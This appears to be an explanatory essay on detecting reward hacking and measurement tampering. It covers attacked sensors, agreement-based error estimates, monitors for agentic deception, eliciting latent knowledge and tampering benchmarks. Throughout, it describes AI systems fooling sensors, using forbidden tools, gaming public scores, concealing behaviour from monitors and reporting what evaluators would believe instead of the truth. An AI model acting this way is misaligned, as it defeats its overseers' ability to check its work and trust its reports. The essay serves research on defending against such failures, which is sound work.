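The proof compares two explanations of the same readings. Each explanation consists of a state and a set of at most $k$ corrupted sensors, so the two sets together contain at most $2k$ sensors. All the other sensors are honest under both explanations, so both states would produce the same readings on them. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

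Conversely, suppose that removing some $2k$ sensors leaves two states with identical readings on the rest. The attacker can split the $2k$ sensors into two groups of $k$ and make one group match the first state and the other match the second. Each state is then consistent with all the readings if $k$ sensors are false.

Suppose a car moves at a constant speed. Successive readings from a position sensor give both the car's position and its speed, but a speedometer gives only its speed. Three position sensors are therefore enough to withstand an attack on one sensor. Two position sensors and ten speedometers are not, because if the two position sensors disagree by 100 metres, the speedometer readings can't be used to tell which is right.

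If half or more of the sensors are under attack, removing $2k$ of them leaves none, so recovery is impossible for any system. With exactly half under attack, the unattacked sensors can indicate one state and the attacked ones another, and the evaluator can't tell which group is right.

Noise makes a majority vote harder because honest sensors no longer agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues instead look for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent over time with an estimate based on that group alone. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them under attack, only the honest group passed the test out of ten possible groups of three. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of sensors. With 15 sensors, five of them under attack, there are 3,003 groups, so the researchers used a logic solver to speed up the search.

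All of these results depend on a limit to how many sensors an attacker can control. Training may push a system past that limit, because it reinforces any behaviour that fools enough sensors to earn a reward. A system that could fool only one sensor at the start may later be able to fool three.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator knows what each honest sensor shows in each state, but often she doesn't. For example, she might have three AI judges that each pass or fail a report, without knowing how often each judge is wrong.

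Suppose a share $p$ of the reports is good, and sensor $i$ passes a share $a_i$ of the good reports and $b_i$ of the bad ones. Let $J_i=a_i-b_i$. A perfect sensor has $J=1$, and one that decides by coin flip has $J=0$. Assume the sensors' errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among the good reports, whether one sensor passes a report gives no information about whether another will, and the same holds among the bad ones.

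Two such sensors still tend to agree, because both respond to the outcome. Their *covariance* is the share of reports that both pass, minus the product of their separate pass rates:

$$c_{ij}=\big[p\,a_ia_j+(1-p)\,b_ib_j\big]-\big[p\,a_i+(1-p)b_i\big]\big[p\,a_j+(1-p)b_j\big]=p(1-p)J_iJ_j.$$

As an example, take $p=0.5$ and the following sensors.

| Sensor | Passes good reports | Passes bad reports | $J$ | Overall pass rate |
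|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 65% |

The covariances are $c_{12}=0.12$, $c_{13}=0.10$ and $c_{23}=0.075$.

If the evaluator has only sensors 1 and 2, she learns that each passes half of the reports and that their covariance is 0.12. These numbers would be the same if the two sensors swapped error rates, or if only 40% of the reports were good and each sensor passed about 92% of the good ones and 22% of the bad ones. Even if she assumes that both sensors do better than a coin flip, the share of good reports could be from about 32% to 68%.

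With three sensors, she can combine the covariances so that the other sensors cancel out:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=p(1-p)J_1^2=\frac{0.12\times0.10}{0.075}=0.16.$$

She still needs $p$, which she can get from how the three results vary together. Let $X_i$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, let $m_i$ be the overall pass rate, and let $t$ be the average of $(X_1-m_1)(X_2-m_2)(X_3-m_3)$. Then $t=p(1-p)(1-2p)J_1J_2J_3$, and therefore

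$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{4+t^2/(c_{12}c_{13}c_{23})}.$$

Here $t=0$, so $p(1-p)=0.25$ and $p=0.5$. Dividing 0.16 by 0.25 gives $J_1^2=0.64$, so $J_1=0.8$. The same method gives $J_2$ and $J_3$. The error rates are then $a_i=m_i+(1-p)J_i$ and $b_i=m_i-pJ_i$. For sensor 3, they are $0.65+0.25=0.9$ and $0.65-0.25=0.4$.

The one remaining ambiguity is that the data would be the same if "good" and "bad" were swapped everywhere and all three values of $J$ were negative. Knowing that one of the sensors passes good reports more often than bad ones is enough to rule this out.

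Allman and colleagues derive such results from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that covers any number $r$ of hidden classes. For each sensor, write a table with one row per class, giving the probability of each result. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. Three sensors identify everything except the names of the classes if all classes occur and

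$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2.$$

With two classes and pass-or-fail sensors, the right-hand side is 6 and no rank can exceed 2. All three ranks must then be 2, so no sensor may have $J=0$. For more classes, $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ pass-or-fail sensors are enough for almost all error rates, so five are enough for three or four classes.

As with a single inspection, weak sensors need a lot of data. If all three have $J=0.1$ and half of the reports are good, each covariance is 0.0025, about the same as its standard error after 10,000 reports.

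### One trick that fools all three

Suppose training changes the mix to 30% good reports, 30% plainly bad ones and 40% fluent fakes, and every sensor passes a fake exactly as often as it passes a good report. The sensors' errors are then no longer independent given the outcome, because a bad report that has passed one sensor is probably a fake and so is more likely to pass the others.

But the errors are still independent given whether a report *looks* good, so the formulas exactly recover the share that looks good, 70%, and give the same values of $J$ as before. The evaluator concludes that 70% of the reports are good and that sensor 1 passes 10% of the bad ones. In fact, 30% are good, and sensor 1 passes about 56% of the bad ones.

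She could not detect the problem from the data, because the model fits every observation. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would only make her more confident. Agreement between sensors identifies whatever hidden property makes them agree, which here is how good the outcome looks.

If the fakes passed at slightly different rates, they would form a third class, and five sensors could in principle identify its share. She would have to know there were three classes, and she would still need to find out which were good. She could learn this from an audit, or perhaps from a sensor with a different weakness, such as a tampering detector trained on trusted cases.

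### A second view in training

Recent work on training language models uses extra views of this kind. *STAR-GRPO* compares two scores of the same answer and proves a limit on any test based only on the difference between them. The test's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least $1-V$, where $V$ is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of this difference for clean and attacked answers. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If $V=0.6$, the two error rates add up to at least 40%. If an attack shifts both scores equally, their difference doesn't change, so $V=0$ and the comparison misses the attack.

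In one experiment, the policy and the reward model numbered their *tokens* (words or pieces of words) differently. A faulty connection passed the policy's token numbers to the reward model without converting them, so the reward model scored something other than the text a user would read. Training on this score alone raised it from −1.9 to 9.6, while the answers grew to the maximum length.

The second view converted the answer into readable text before scoring it. With both views, the score of the readable text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. However, this run trained directly on that score and used the disagreement only to weight each answer. The average weight stayed above 0.98, so most of the benefit probably came from scoring the readable text.

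Another experiment shows more clearly what the comparison adds. A model learned to answer medical questions from one AI judge's scores, and an answer received less weight when that judge scored it much higher than a second judge did. A third judge, not used in training, gave the resulting model an average score of 0.317, compared with 0.271 after ordinary training. The share of grading criteria credited by the training judge but not by the third judge fell only from 24.6% to 22.0%. The first two judges may have made many of the same mistakes, which comparing their scores couldn't reveal, or the third judge may have been stricter.

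A second view can also show how a system arrived at its answer. In one of the prediction tasks designed by Prasad and colleagues, the correct labels are coin flips, so no honest method has an expected accuracy above 50%. An agent can still get a high public score by trying many programs and keeping the one that scores highest. With 20 labels, a random program gets at least 16 right about 0.6% of the time, so the best of 200 independent tries has about a 69% chance of reaching 80% accuracy. The selected program may look the same as one that an honest agent wrote on its first try, but the work log distinguishes the two cases.

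Two AI judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking in this task, and in all 41 they relied on the log rather than the submitted code. In the median case, the steps they cited covered about half of the log. Across all three tasks, by contrast, the judges agreed on 681 cases, and in 409 of these at least one judge found the hack directly visible in the code. These figures show where the judges found their evidence, but they don't establish that the code alone would have been insufficient. The judges disagreed most often on the coin-flip task.

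Some of what an agent writes is easier to change than what it does. Prasad and colleagues compared runs in which an agent hacked whether or not it was told to avoid invalid shortcuts. With the instruction, the share of agents that openly questioned the validity of their own method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. An evaluator who used one set of write-ups to estimate how often hacking agents admit a problem would have been wrong about the other set.

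### Paying a monitor to find hacks

Reading complete logs takes time, so it is natural to give the job to another model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe this as a game. An agent does a task and receives a reward based on what the evaluator sees. A monitor reads the full record and either points to a deception or reports that there is none. A fixed *verifier* then checks the monitor's report and gives it a score $V$:

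- $c$ if the report correctly exposes a deception,
- 0 if it correctly finds none,
- $-c$ if it is wrong.

The monitor receives $V$, and the agent receives its observed reward minus $\lambda V$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In an equilibrium, the monitor writes the highest-scoring report for every possible record, and the agent chooses its best policy against this monitor.

If the verifier is perfect, and the expected penalty for deception exceeds what the agent gains from it, every equilibrium has a truthful monitor and an honest agent. The same is true if the verifier's average score for any report is off by less than $c/2$ and the penalty is large enough to allow for the errors. The $c/2$ limit comes from honest records, where the right report should earn 0 and a false accusation $-c$. An error of $\varepsilon$ can lower the right report's score to $-\varepsilon$ and raise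 the false accusation's to $-c+\varepsilon$, but the right report still scores higher if $\varepsilon<c/2$.

The theorem assumes that the record contains evidence of every deception. In the vault example, the monitor would have to see the system paste up the picture. A monitor that saw only the camera images would be in the same position as the evaluator.

In one experiment, models answered questions with a search tool and could also use a forbidden tool that returned the correct answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

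| Training | Used the forbidden tool | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the outcome only | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 37.0% | 35.1% |
| Fixed monitor with a verifier | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| Monitor that trains alongside the agent | 0.0% | 47.4% |

Access to the full record wasn't enough, because the fixed monitors missed too much. The quality of the verifier also mattered. One version didn't check whether the monitor's quotations appeared in the record. It approved about half of the false claims, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. By Li and colleagues' measure, the versions that worked had errors below $c/2$ and those that failed had errors above it. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, because the theorem limits the worst error on any record, while the experiment measured error rates over many records.

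It also helped that the forbidden tool left an obvious trace in the record.

### When a wider view can hurt

An extra sensor can't make the evaluator's best possible decision worse, because she can always ignore it, but she may use it badly. Suppose one method is worth 10 and fills the log with harmless warnings, while another is worth 6 and leaves a clean log. If the evaluator sees only the results, she values both methods correctly, and training favours the better one. If she also sees the log and mistakes the warnings for a failure half the time, the better method might look worth only 5, and training would favour the worse one.

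Li and colleagues found a drawback of this kind in an online shopping task. A fixed monitor stopped the model Gemma-3-4B from using forbidden tools, but the model then completed only 17% of its tasks within the rules. The model completed 67% when the monitor trained alongside it. They explain that a monitor strict enough to stop deception can also keep a model from learning the task.

Training against a monitor can also teach a system to conceal what it does. One precaution is to keep some sensors out of the reward, as *STAR-GRPO* did with its third judge. Training then doesn't directly reinforce behaviour that fools those sensors, so their measured error rates should stay accurate for longer.

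This protection weakens if the evaluator uses the sensor she kept back to choose between finished models. Suppose she trains 20 models, and each has a 5% chance of learning a trick that also fools that sensor. The chance that at least one learns such a trick is about 64%, and that model may well get the highest score.

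## Asking the system what it knows

Sensors and monitors give the evaluator information from outside the system being trained, but the system may already have the information she needs. To compare guarding the vault with pasting up a picture, it may have to predict what the camera will show in each case, and it can hardly predict what the camera will show in the second case without representing the picture in some form. If the system reported the picture, the evaluator could tell state C from state A without another sensor.

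In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a system to report what it knows. Their example is a vault that guards a diamond and runs on a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of those might let the diamond be stolen while the video still looks perfect. The predictor's *latent knowledge* is whatever it represents about the vault that the video doesn't show.

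Their first proposal is to add a *reporter*, a second output of the same model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter can use everything the predictor has computed. People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly where they are not.

Christiano and colleagues look for clear cases of knowledge instead of defining it exactly. In these cases, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the theft and makes the model's predictions more accurate. If the model contains no such feature, there is no knowledge of the theft for the reporter to extract.

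### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce either of two reporters. An *honest reporter* answers from what the predictor represents about the vault. An *evaluation simulator* uses only the predicted video to work out what the evaluator would conclude.

| What happened | Evaluator's judgement | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | there | there | there |
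| Diamond gone, nothing hidden | gone | gone | gone |
| Diamond gone, crooked picture over the lens | gone | gone | gone |
| Diamond gone, perfect picture over the lens | there | gone | there |

The evaluator can label the first three cases correctly, and the two reporters give the same answers on them, so they get the same score however many such cases she adds. The reporters differ only in the last case, where her own label would be wrong.

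If wrong labels get into the training data, the simulator scores higher than the honest reporter. If 10 of 10,000 labels are wrong because a picture fooled the evaluator, the simulator matches all 10,000, while the honest reporter matches 99.9%. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they see several ways to reduce it. For example, training could penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong, and people could recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in doubtful cases. But even if every error were removed, the honest reporter would only tie with the simulator.

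An honest reporter works like an extra sensor because its answers differ between A and C. The simulator adds no information, since its answer depends only on the image, which is the same in both.

### Better-informed evaluators

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for a plausible case in which it would fail. They usually assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The two networks may be very different.

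One proposal is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then label the case. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer answers "there", but the operator's label is "gone", so training penalizes it.

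The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter gets every training case right but would still miss an attack that no person could have devised, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect people don't know about.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects, and the operator could then include those effects in new training cases. But the predictor learns whatever improves its predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it, and teaching people everything it has learned might take far more computation than training it did. In that case, a reporter could simulate the best-informed evaluator that the computing budget allows and fail only on tricks she can't detect. Teaching people would still be an improvement because it leaves fewer ways to fool the evaluator, but it wouldn't make the reporter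 honest.

People might instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, assuming they could learn to use it. But this model may have no variable for the diamond. People could still easily work out where the diamond is if the model records what is at each point in space. A model built from stranger concepts might have no obvious translation, and people could use it to predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch* and consider it a central part of the problem.

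### Penalties on complex or slow reporters

When both reporters match every label, developers can try to make training prefer the honest one in another way, such as by penalizing complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how the evaluator reasons, while an honest reporter needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to hers.

But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of the evaluator stays the same size. Suppose describing how she reasons takes a million parameters, and the dictionary needs one parameter for every 100 in the predictor. With a predictor of 50 million parameters, the dictionary needs 500,000, so the honest reporter is simpler. With a predictor of a billion, the dictionary needs 10 million, and the penalty favours the simulator.

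Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. They imagine people in this world who see only the number of live cells in each large block and who think in terms of moving objects. An honest reporter needs to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. A simulator needs only the rules by which people expect the objects to move and change, and these can be much shorter than the patterns if the patterns are large.

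A second idea is to penalize computation. The predictor has already computed what happened, so an honest reporter might only need to look it up, while a simulator has to work through the evaluator's reasoning to answer even one question. In the counterexample, that reasoning is fairly easy for every training question, and the computation it takes doesn't depend on the predictor. Looking up the answer among ten trillion variables could therefore take longer than simulating the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the others, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the honest reporter a lasting advantage.

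They also consider penalizing a reporter for using late steps of the predictor's computation. If the predictor works through events in order, it represents the theft before it finishes the video, so an honest reporter could answer earlier than the simulator. But suppose a robber first takes control of the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, the evaluator is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will disappear is still uncertain, so the simulator can answer before the honest reporter.

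The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for further ideas that the center held in early 2022. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly when the situation changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The honest reporter gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "gone" to "there".

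To use this, a training algorithm needs to measure how much the situation has changed. The obvious measure, the change in the predictor's internal state, can fail because the predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but describes a very different world, so even the honest reporter's answers would change sharply after a small change in the internal state. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

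Each of these deliberately demanding counterexamples shows that a method could fail for some imaginable predictor, but not that it would fail for the models people train. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that there is a method that works even in the worst case.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove limits that apply to a whole class of training methods, whereas a list of failed proposals can't show that the next one will fail. They represent training as a *causal influence diagram*, which contains variables for facts about the world, the system's decision and its score. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the system observes that variable before deciding. Any other arrow means that the first variable influences the second.

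In one of their examples, a system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it directly. A variable is *latent* for a person or system that doesn't observe it directly. Because sunshine is latent for the developers, their diagram can't contain an arrow directly from sunshine to the score.

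Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $D$ the system's answer and $x$ what the system observes. An answer is *truthful* if $D=Y$. It is *honest* if it is the value that the system itself considers most likely:

$$D\in\arg\max_y P_{\text{system}}(Y=y\mid x).$$

A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest and still say something false. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who trusts them will sometimes repeat a mistake because he lacks information. Another referee might have a bad model of the world, such as a false belief that his linesmen take bribes, and overrule a correct call.

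Under this definition, a system is honest if it reports its best guess, even if it doesn't say how confident it is. For example, a system that gives the diamond a 60% chance of being in the vault is honest if it answers "there". An evaluator who would act on a 40% risk of theft should ask for the probability.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones:

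- What the system observes must determine $Y$. This is the earlier condition for identifying an outcome, applied to the system's observations instead of the evaluator's.
- The system must be capable enough, in the sense that its regret stays below some threshold under a wide range of changes to its environment.

The second condition rests on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). If a system's regret stays below $\delta$ under all such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices. For small $\delta$, the error in this model is at most proportional to $\delta$. Richens and Everitt conclude that the system must have learned such a model.

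Friedl and colleagues use this to show that the system gives the true value of $Y$ a probability of at least $1-C\delta$, for some constant $C$. When $C\delta$ is below 1/2, the system gives the true value a higher probability than any other value, so its honest answer is true. If $C$ were 20, a regret $\delta$ below 0.025 would be enough.

This is encouraging, because it means rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. But developers can only reward answers they judge to be true.

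### Mistakes that a system can learn

Friedl and colleagues study fallible feedback by adding the evaluator's verdict $E$ to the diagram. The system scores 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some question in training, the system's observations make one verdict most likely and a different answer most likely to be true. By Theorem 5.1, every fully capable system is then dishonest, because it is scored on matching the verdict.

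Their main example is a system that judges whether code is correct, with an engineer who supplies the labels. Suppose a certain kind of bug makes code fail, and the system always recognizes it. If the engineer misses 30% of these bugs, answering "incorrect" scores 0.7 on average and "correct" scores 0.3, so the honest answer still scores higher even though many labels are wrong. If she misses 70%, the scores swap, and the system scores higher by calling broken code correct.

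A low average error rate doesn't guarantee honesty, because the system may be able to predict when the errors occur. Suppose the engineer misses 30% of the bugs when she is rested and 70% when she is tired. If she is tired a quarter of the time, she misses 40% overall. A system that can't tell when she is tired does best by always answering "incorrect", which scores 0.6. A system that is told when she will review each piece of code can answer "incorrect" in the morning and "correct" late at night, and score 0.7.

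The theorem guarantees dishonesty only for systems that get the best possible score. If one piece of code in 1,000 contains such a bug, always answering honestly lowers the overall score by just 0.0001. An actual training run might not find such a small improvement. The proof also covers only answers in training, so it doesn't show how a system that copies this one mistake would answer questions outside the training data.

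To call an answer dishonest, we also need to know that the system believes something else. Friedl and colleagues infer this from the theorem about capable systems, but the exact version that Richens and Everitt prove covers only variables that influence the score. If some kind of bug never affected the engineer's labels, the theorem would give no reason to think that the system had learned to recognize it, and its answer "correct" might be an honest mistake.

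### Perfect labels are not enough

Now suppose the engineer labels every piece of code in training correctly. The system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or how she would label it. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*, where two goals have the same best policies under all the conditions that occur in training. The two predictions can differ when people later use the system to check *adversarial* code, which someone has written to contain failures too subtle for her to notice.

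Theorem 5.2 says that such training may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider a system that predicts the engineer's label perfectly for any code, ordinary or adversarial.
2. On the training code, her labels are all correct. The system therefore gets the highest possible score there, just as an honest one would.
3. Assume that training is *indifferent*, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any system that performs perfectly in training. It may then produce this one.
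4. On some adversarial code, the engineer would be wrong. The system gives her wrong answer, while an honest system with the same abilities would give the right one.

More ordinary code wouldn't help, because the two systems agree on all of it. The simulator may detect the hidden bug and use that knowledge to predict that she will miss it, so its failure isn't a lack of skill.

Rewards that make honesty the best strategy in each case don't solve this problem. Economists have designed auctions in which bidders do best by revealing what an item is worth to them, and these work because the auctioneer hands over the item and collects the payment. As Friedl and colleagues point out, a trained system has to stay honest when no reward follows its answer.

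### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 shows that training *may* produce a simulator, but does not give the probability. A method that produced one in every run and a method that did so once in a million runs would both fail to give certainty, but the difference would matter a great deal to developers.

Much of the conclusion also comes from the assumption of indifference. If training may produce any system with a perfect score, and a simulator has a perfect score, then training may produce a simulator. The proof adds that correct labels don't lower the simulator's score, which is useful because one might have expected perfect feedback to be enough.

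Actual training methods aren't completely indifferent between solutions. They find some more easily than others, and the penalties on complexity and computation are attempts to use this. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than the theorem, stating that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. But a training algorithm could receive feedback only on behaviour and still reliably find the honest reporter first. If developers had good reason to believe that their algorithm did this, the theorem wouldn't apply. They might find such a reason in how training generalises or in evidence from the model's internals.

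Developers can also change the training data by planting subtle failures in code and labeling the code themselves. This would rule out a system that simulates an engineer who doesn't know where the failures are, but not one that simulates the people who planted them. This is the human operator counterexample again, and the theorem still applies as long as some code would fool those people too.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they set ontology mismatch aside. Without this assumption, the encouraging result, Theorem 4.1, may not apply. It compares the truth about $Y$ with the system's belief about $Y$, and a system that has no concept of a diamond may have no such belief. The impossibility result depends less on shared concepts, because a simulator only has to predict what people will answer, in their own terms.

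Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 are also restricted to decisions that affect the score directly, rather than by changing the world first. This restriction suits a system that labels code, but not one that also runs the vault, because its actions there change what the evaluator sees. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need this restriction.

### Not knowing what the system learned to report

The evaluator couldn't tell from the vault camera whether state A or state C had occurred, because both produce the same image. She has a similar problem with a reporter, because she can't tell which of two rules the system has learned when both give the same answers in training. More data of the same kind doesn't help with either problem, and solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other.

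Suppose the evaluator has opened the vault every morning so far and found that the reporter's answer for the night was right. She then knows the state on each of those nights, but she still doesn't know which reporter she has, unless a perfect picture covered the lens on one of them. Conversely, suppose she knows her reporter is honest, but a thief swapped the diamond for a copy without the system detecting it. The reporter will answer "there", and she won't learn that the diamond is gone.

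She can also change how she trains the reporter, and she can test it. She had no such option with the images, because she can't change what happened in the vault last night. For example, she could paste a perfect picture over the lens, take the diamond out and ask the reporter where it is. If the reporter answers "there" although the predictor clearly represents the picture, it isn't honest. The answer "gone" is weaker evidence of honesty, because a reporter that simulates someone who knows about the test would give it too.

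Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to separate the two rules in the training data. They want to train a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. If a guard writes that the diamond was in the vault, the data would record only that the guard wrote this. The system would treat "The diamond was in the vault" as a separate statement that might explain what the guard wrote. The data would record as facts only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs. Asking whether the diamond was there would then be a different question from asking what a person would say about it.

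This clarifies which question the evaluator is asking, but the system still has to learn what the separate statement means. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain what many people say. If the guard, the owner and an insurer all write that the diamond was there, the simplest explanation may be that it was. But all three may have looked at the same camera image. The system could then take the statement to mean "people who saw the image would believe the diamond was there", which would explain the three reports equally well.

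Bengio and colleagues describe their expectation as a premise that still needs testing. They specify what the data-sorting step must do but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Friedl and colleagues write that their own results also apply to an earlier version of this design. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a model might also represent things it can't state in ordinary language.

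## Assumptions that choose between indistinguishable explanations

If an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator both match every label, something other than the labels determines which one the developers get. It could be the training algorithm's bias toward simple rules, the concepts the model learned earlier, or chance. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues on perfect labels assumes that developers know nothing about this choice. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, developers need an assumption about the choice that is likely to be true.

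### Cases where nobody has tampered

An evaluator may be sure of the true outcome in some cases because the system's actions were simple enough for her to follow. For example, a system might start by imitating people and only later, under reinforcement learning, act in ways that nobody understands. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four test problems with this structure. Each case has several yes-or-no measurements and one true outcome. In the *trusted set*, the measurements always match the outcome. In the larger *untrusted set*, they may not, and detection methods have no access to the outcome. When every measurement is positive, the task is to tell whether the outcome is good (a *real positive*) or bad (a *fake positive*).

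One problem is a Python version of the vault. Some lines of code protect a diamond, others try to steal it, and three checks then test the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the code overwrites two of the checks, and a rock as hard as a diamond passes the third. Another problem uses ordinary programming tasks. In one of them, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one, and it passes both tests because each test adds a number to itself.

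The methods start from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. They read its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and most of them use a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a score. Suppose two features of the activations matter. Let $u$ be 1 if the model represents the diamond as present and −1 if it represents it as gone. Let $v$ be 1 if the model expects every measurement to be positive and −1 otherwise. Consider the probe

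$$wu+(1-w)v.$$

In trusted cases $u=v$, so the probe is right whatever $w$ is. A fake positive has $u=-1$ and $v=1$, so its score is $1-2w$. This is 1 if the probe uses only the measurements ($w=0$) and −1 if it uses only the diamond ($w=1$). A training method that keeps the weights as small as possible sets $w=1/2$ and gives every fake positive a score of zero, halfway between the two answers.

Each method needs some further assumption to do better.

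| Method | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Train on trusted cases | learns the outcome where the measurements are right | the outcome is easier to learn than the measurements |
| Look for signs of tampering | learns to recognize untrusted cases where the measurements disagree | successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model |
| Look for odd cases | learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones | fakes are odder than real positives |
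| Erase the measurements | removes what predicts the measurements, then trains on trusted cases | the model represents the outcome separately |

The last method preserves the answer, even though the outcome and the measurements coincide in trusted cases, because it uses the untrusted cases to decide what to remove. Suppose a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, and the diamond is gone in all the negatives. The positives then average $u=0.6$ and $v=1$, and the negatives average −1 for both. The method removes the component along the difference between these averages. What remains is proportional to $u-0.8v$, which is 0.2 for a trusted positive, −0.2 for a trusted negative and −1.8 for a fake. A new probe trained on the trusted cases will therefore classify the fake as negative by a wide margin.

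If only 1% of the positives were fake, the trusted cases would differ from zero by 0.01 in each direction, which noise could easily hide. This fits Roger and colleagues' results on the vault problem, where erasing the measurements beat the other methods when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

Each method's score is how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50%. On the vault problem, four specialized methods beat the simple ones. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether those four came close to a classifier trained on the true outcomes. On a set of stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target, looking for signs of tampering worked best but was far from perfect. A probe trained only on trusted stories scored significantly below 50%, so it tended to rank the fakes above the real positives. The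 untrusted stories included some in which the system made real profits by hacking or forgery, and these may have resembled failure more than a well-executed deception did.

On the programming tasks, the specialized methods did worse than the simple ones. The language model could barely predict the test results, and failed tampering left no strong traces to learn from. Outside the benchmark, if a system tampers with either all of the sensors or none of them, the measurements never disagree and the evaluator has no failed attempts to study.

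These results are from 2023, with models of 0.35 to 7 billion parameters, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The researchers also wrote the fakes themselves or had GPT-4 produce them, so none came from a system that had learned to tamper by being rewarded for it.

### Evaluators with stated weaknesses

Trusted cases come from situations where the evaluator makes no mistakes. Developers can also use her mistakes if they know how those mistakes vary. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator, including her weaknesses, to every training example. After training, they give the model a description of an evaluator without those weaknesses and test whether it behaves as that evaluator would want.

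The idea responds to a limit on how well models can avoid their teachers' mistakes. In earlier experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its mistakes, perhaps because the truth was a simpler pattern than the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect models to fail to avoid systematic errors. For example, "agree with the user" is a very simple rule, and it explains many ratings if raters like agreement.

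In their arithmetic test, a model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and has to judge whether the answer is correct. When the user is wrong, saying so earns 1 and agreeing earns $s$, the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated its value as a label. The researchers tested the model with a stated suggestibility of zero. The rate of wrong agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% with randomly shuffled labels. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels.

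These averages cover nine runs that differed only in random seed. Six learned to follow the label closely, while three kept the original model's tendency to agree. Those three seem to have failed to learn what the label meant, rather than learning it and then extrapolating it wrongly.

The reward formula may explain why the labels mattered so much. Agreeing with a wrong answer earns less reward than correcting it when $s$ is below 1, and more when $s$ is above 1. If the values of $s$ are spread evenly, their average is 1, so a model that can't see the label gets the same average reward for either response. That may be why the unlabelled runs ended almost where the model had started, at 47.4%. A model that can see the label gets more reward for the truth in about half of the training cases. The test therefore measures whether it extends that pattern from a fairly independent evaluator to a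 completely independent one.

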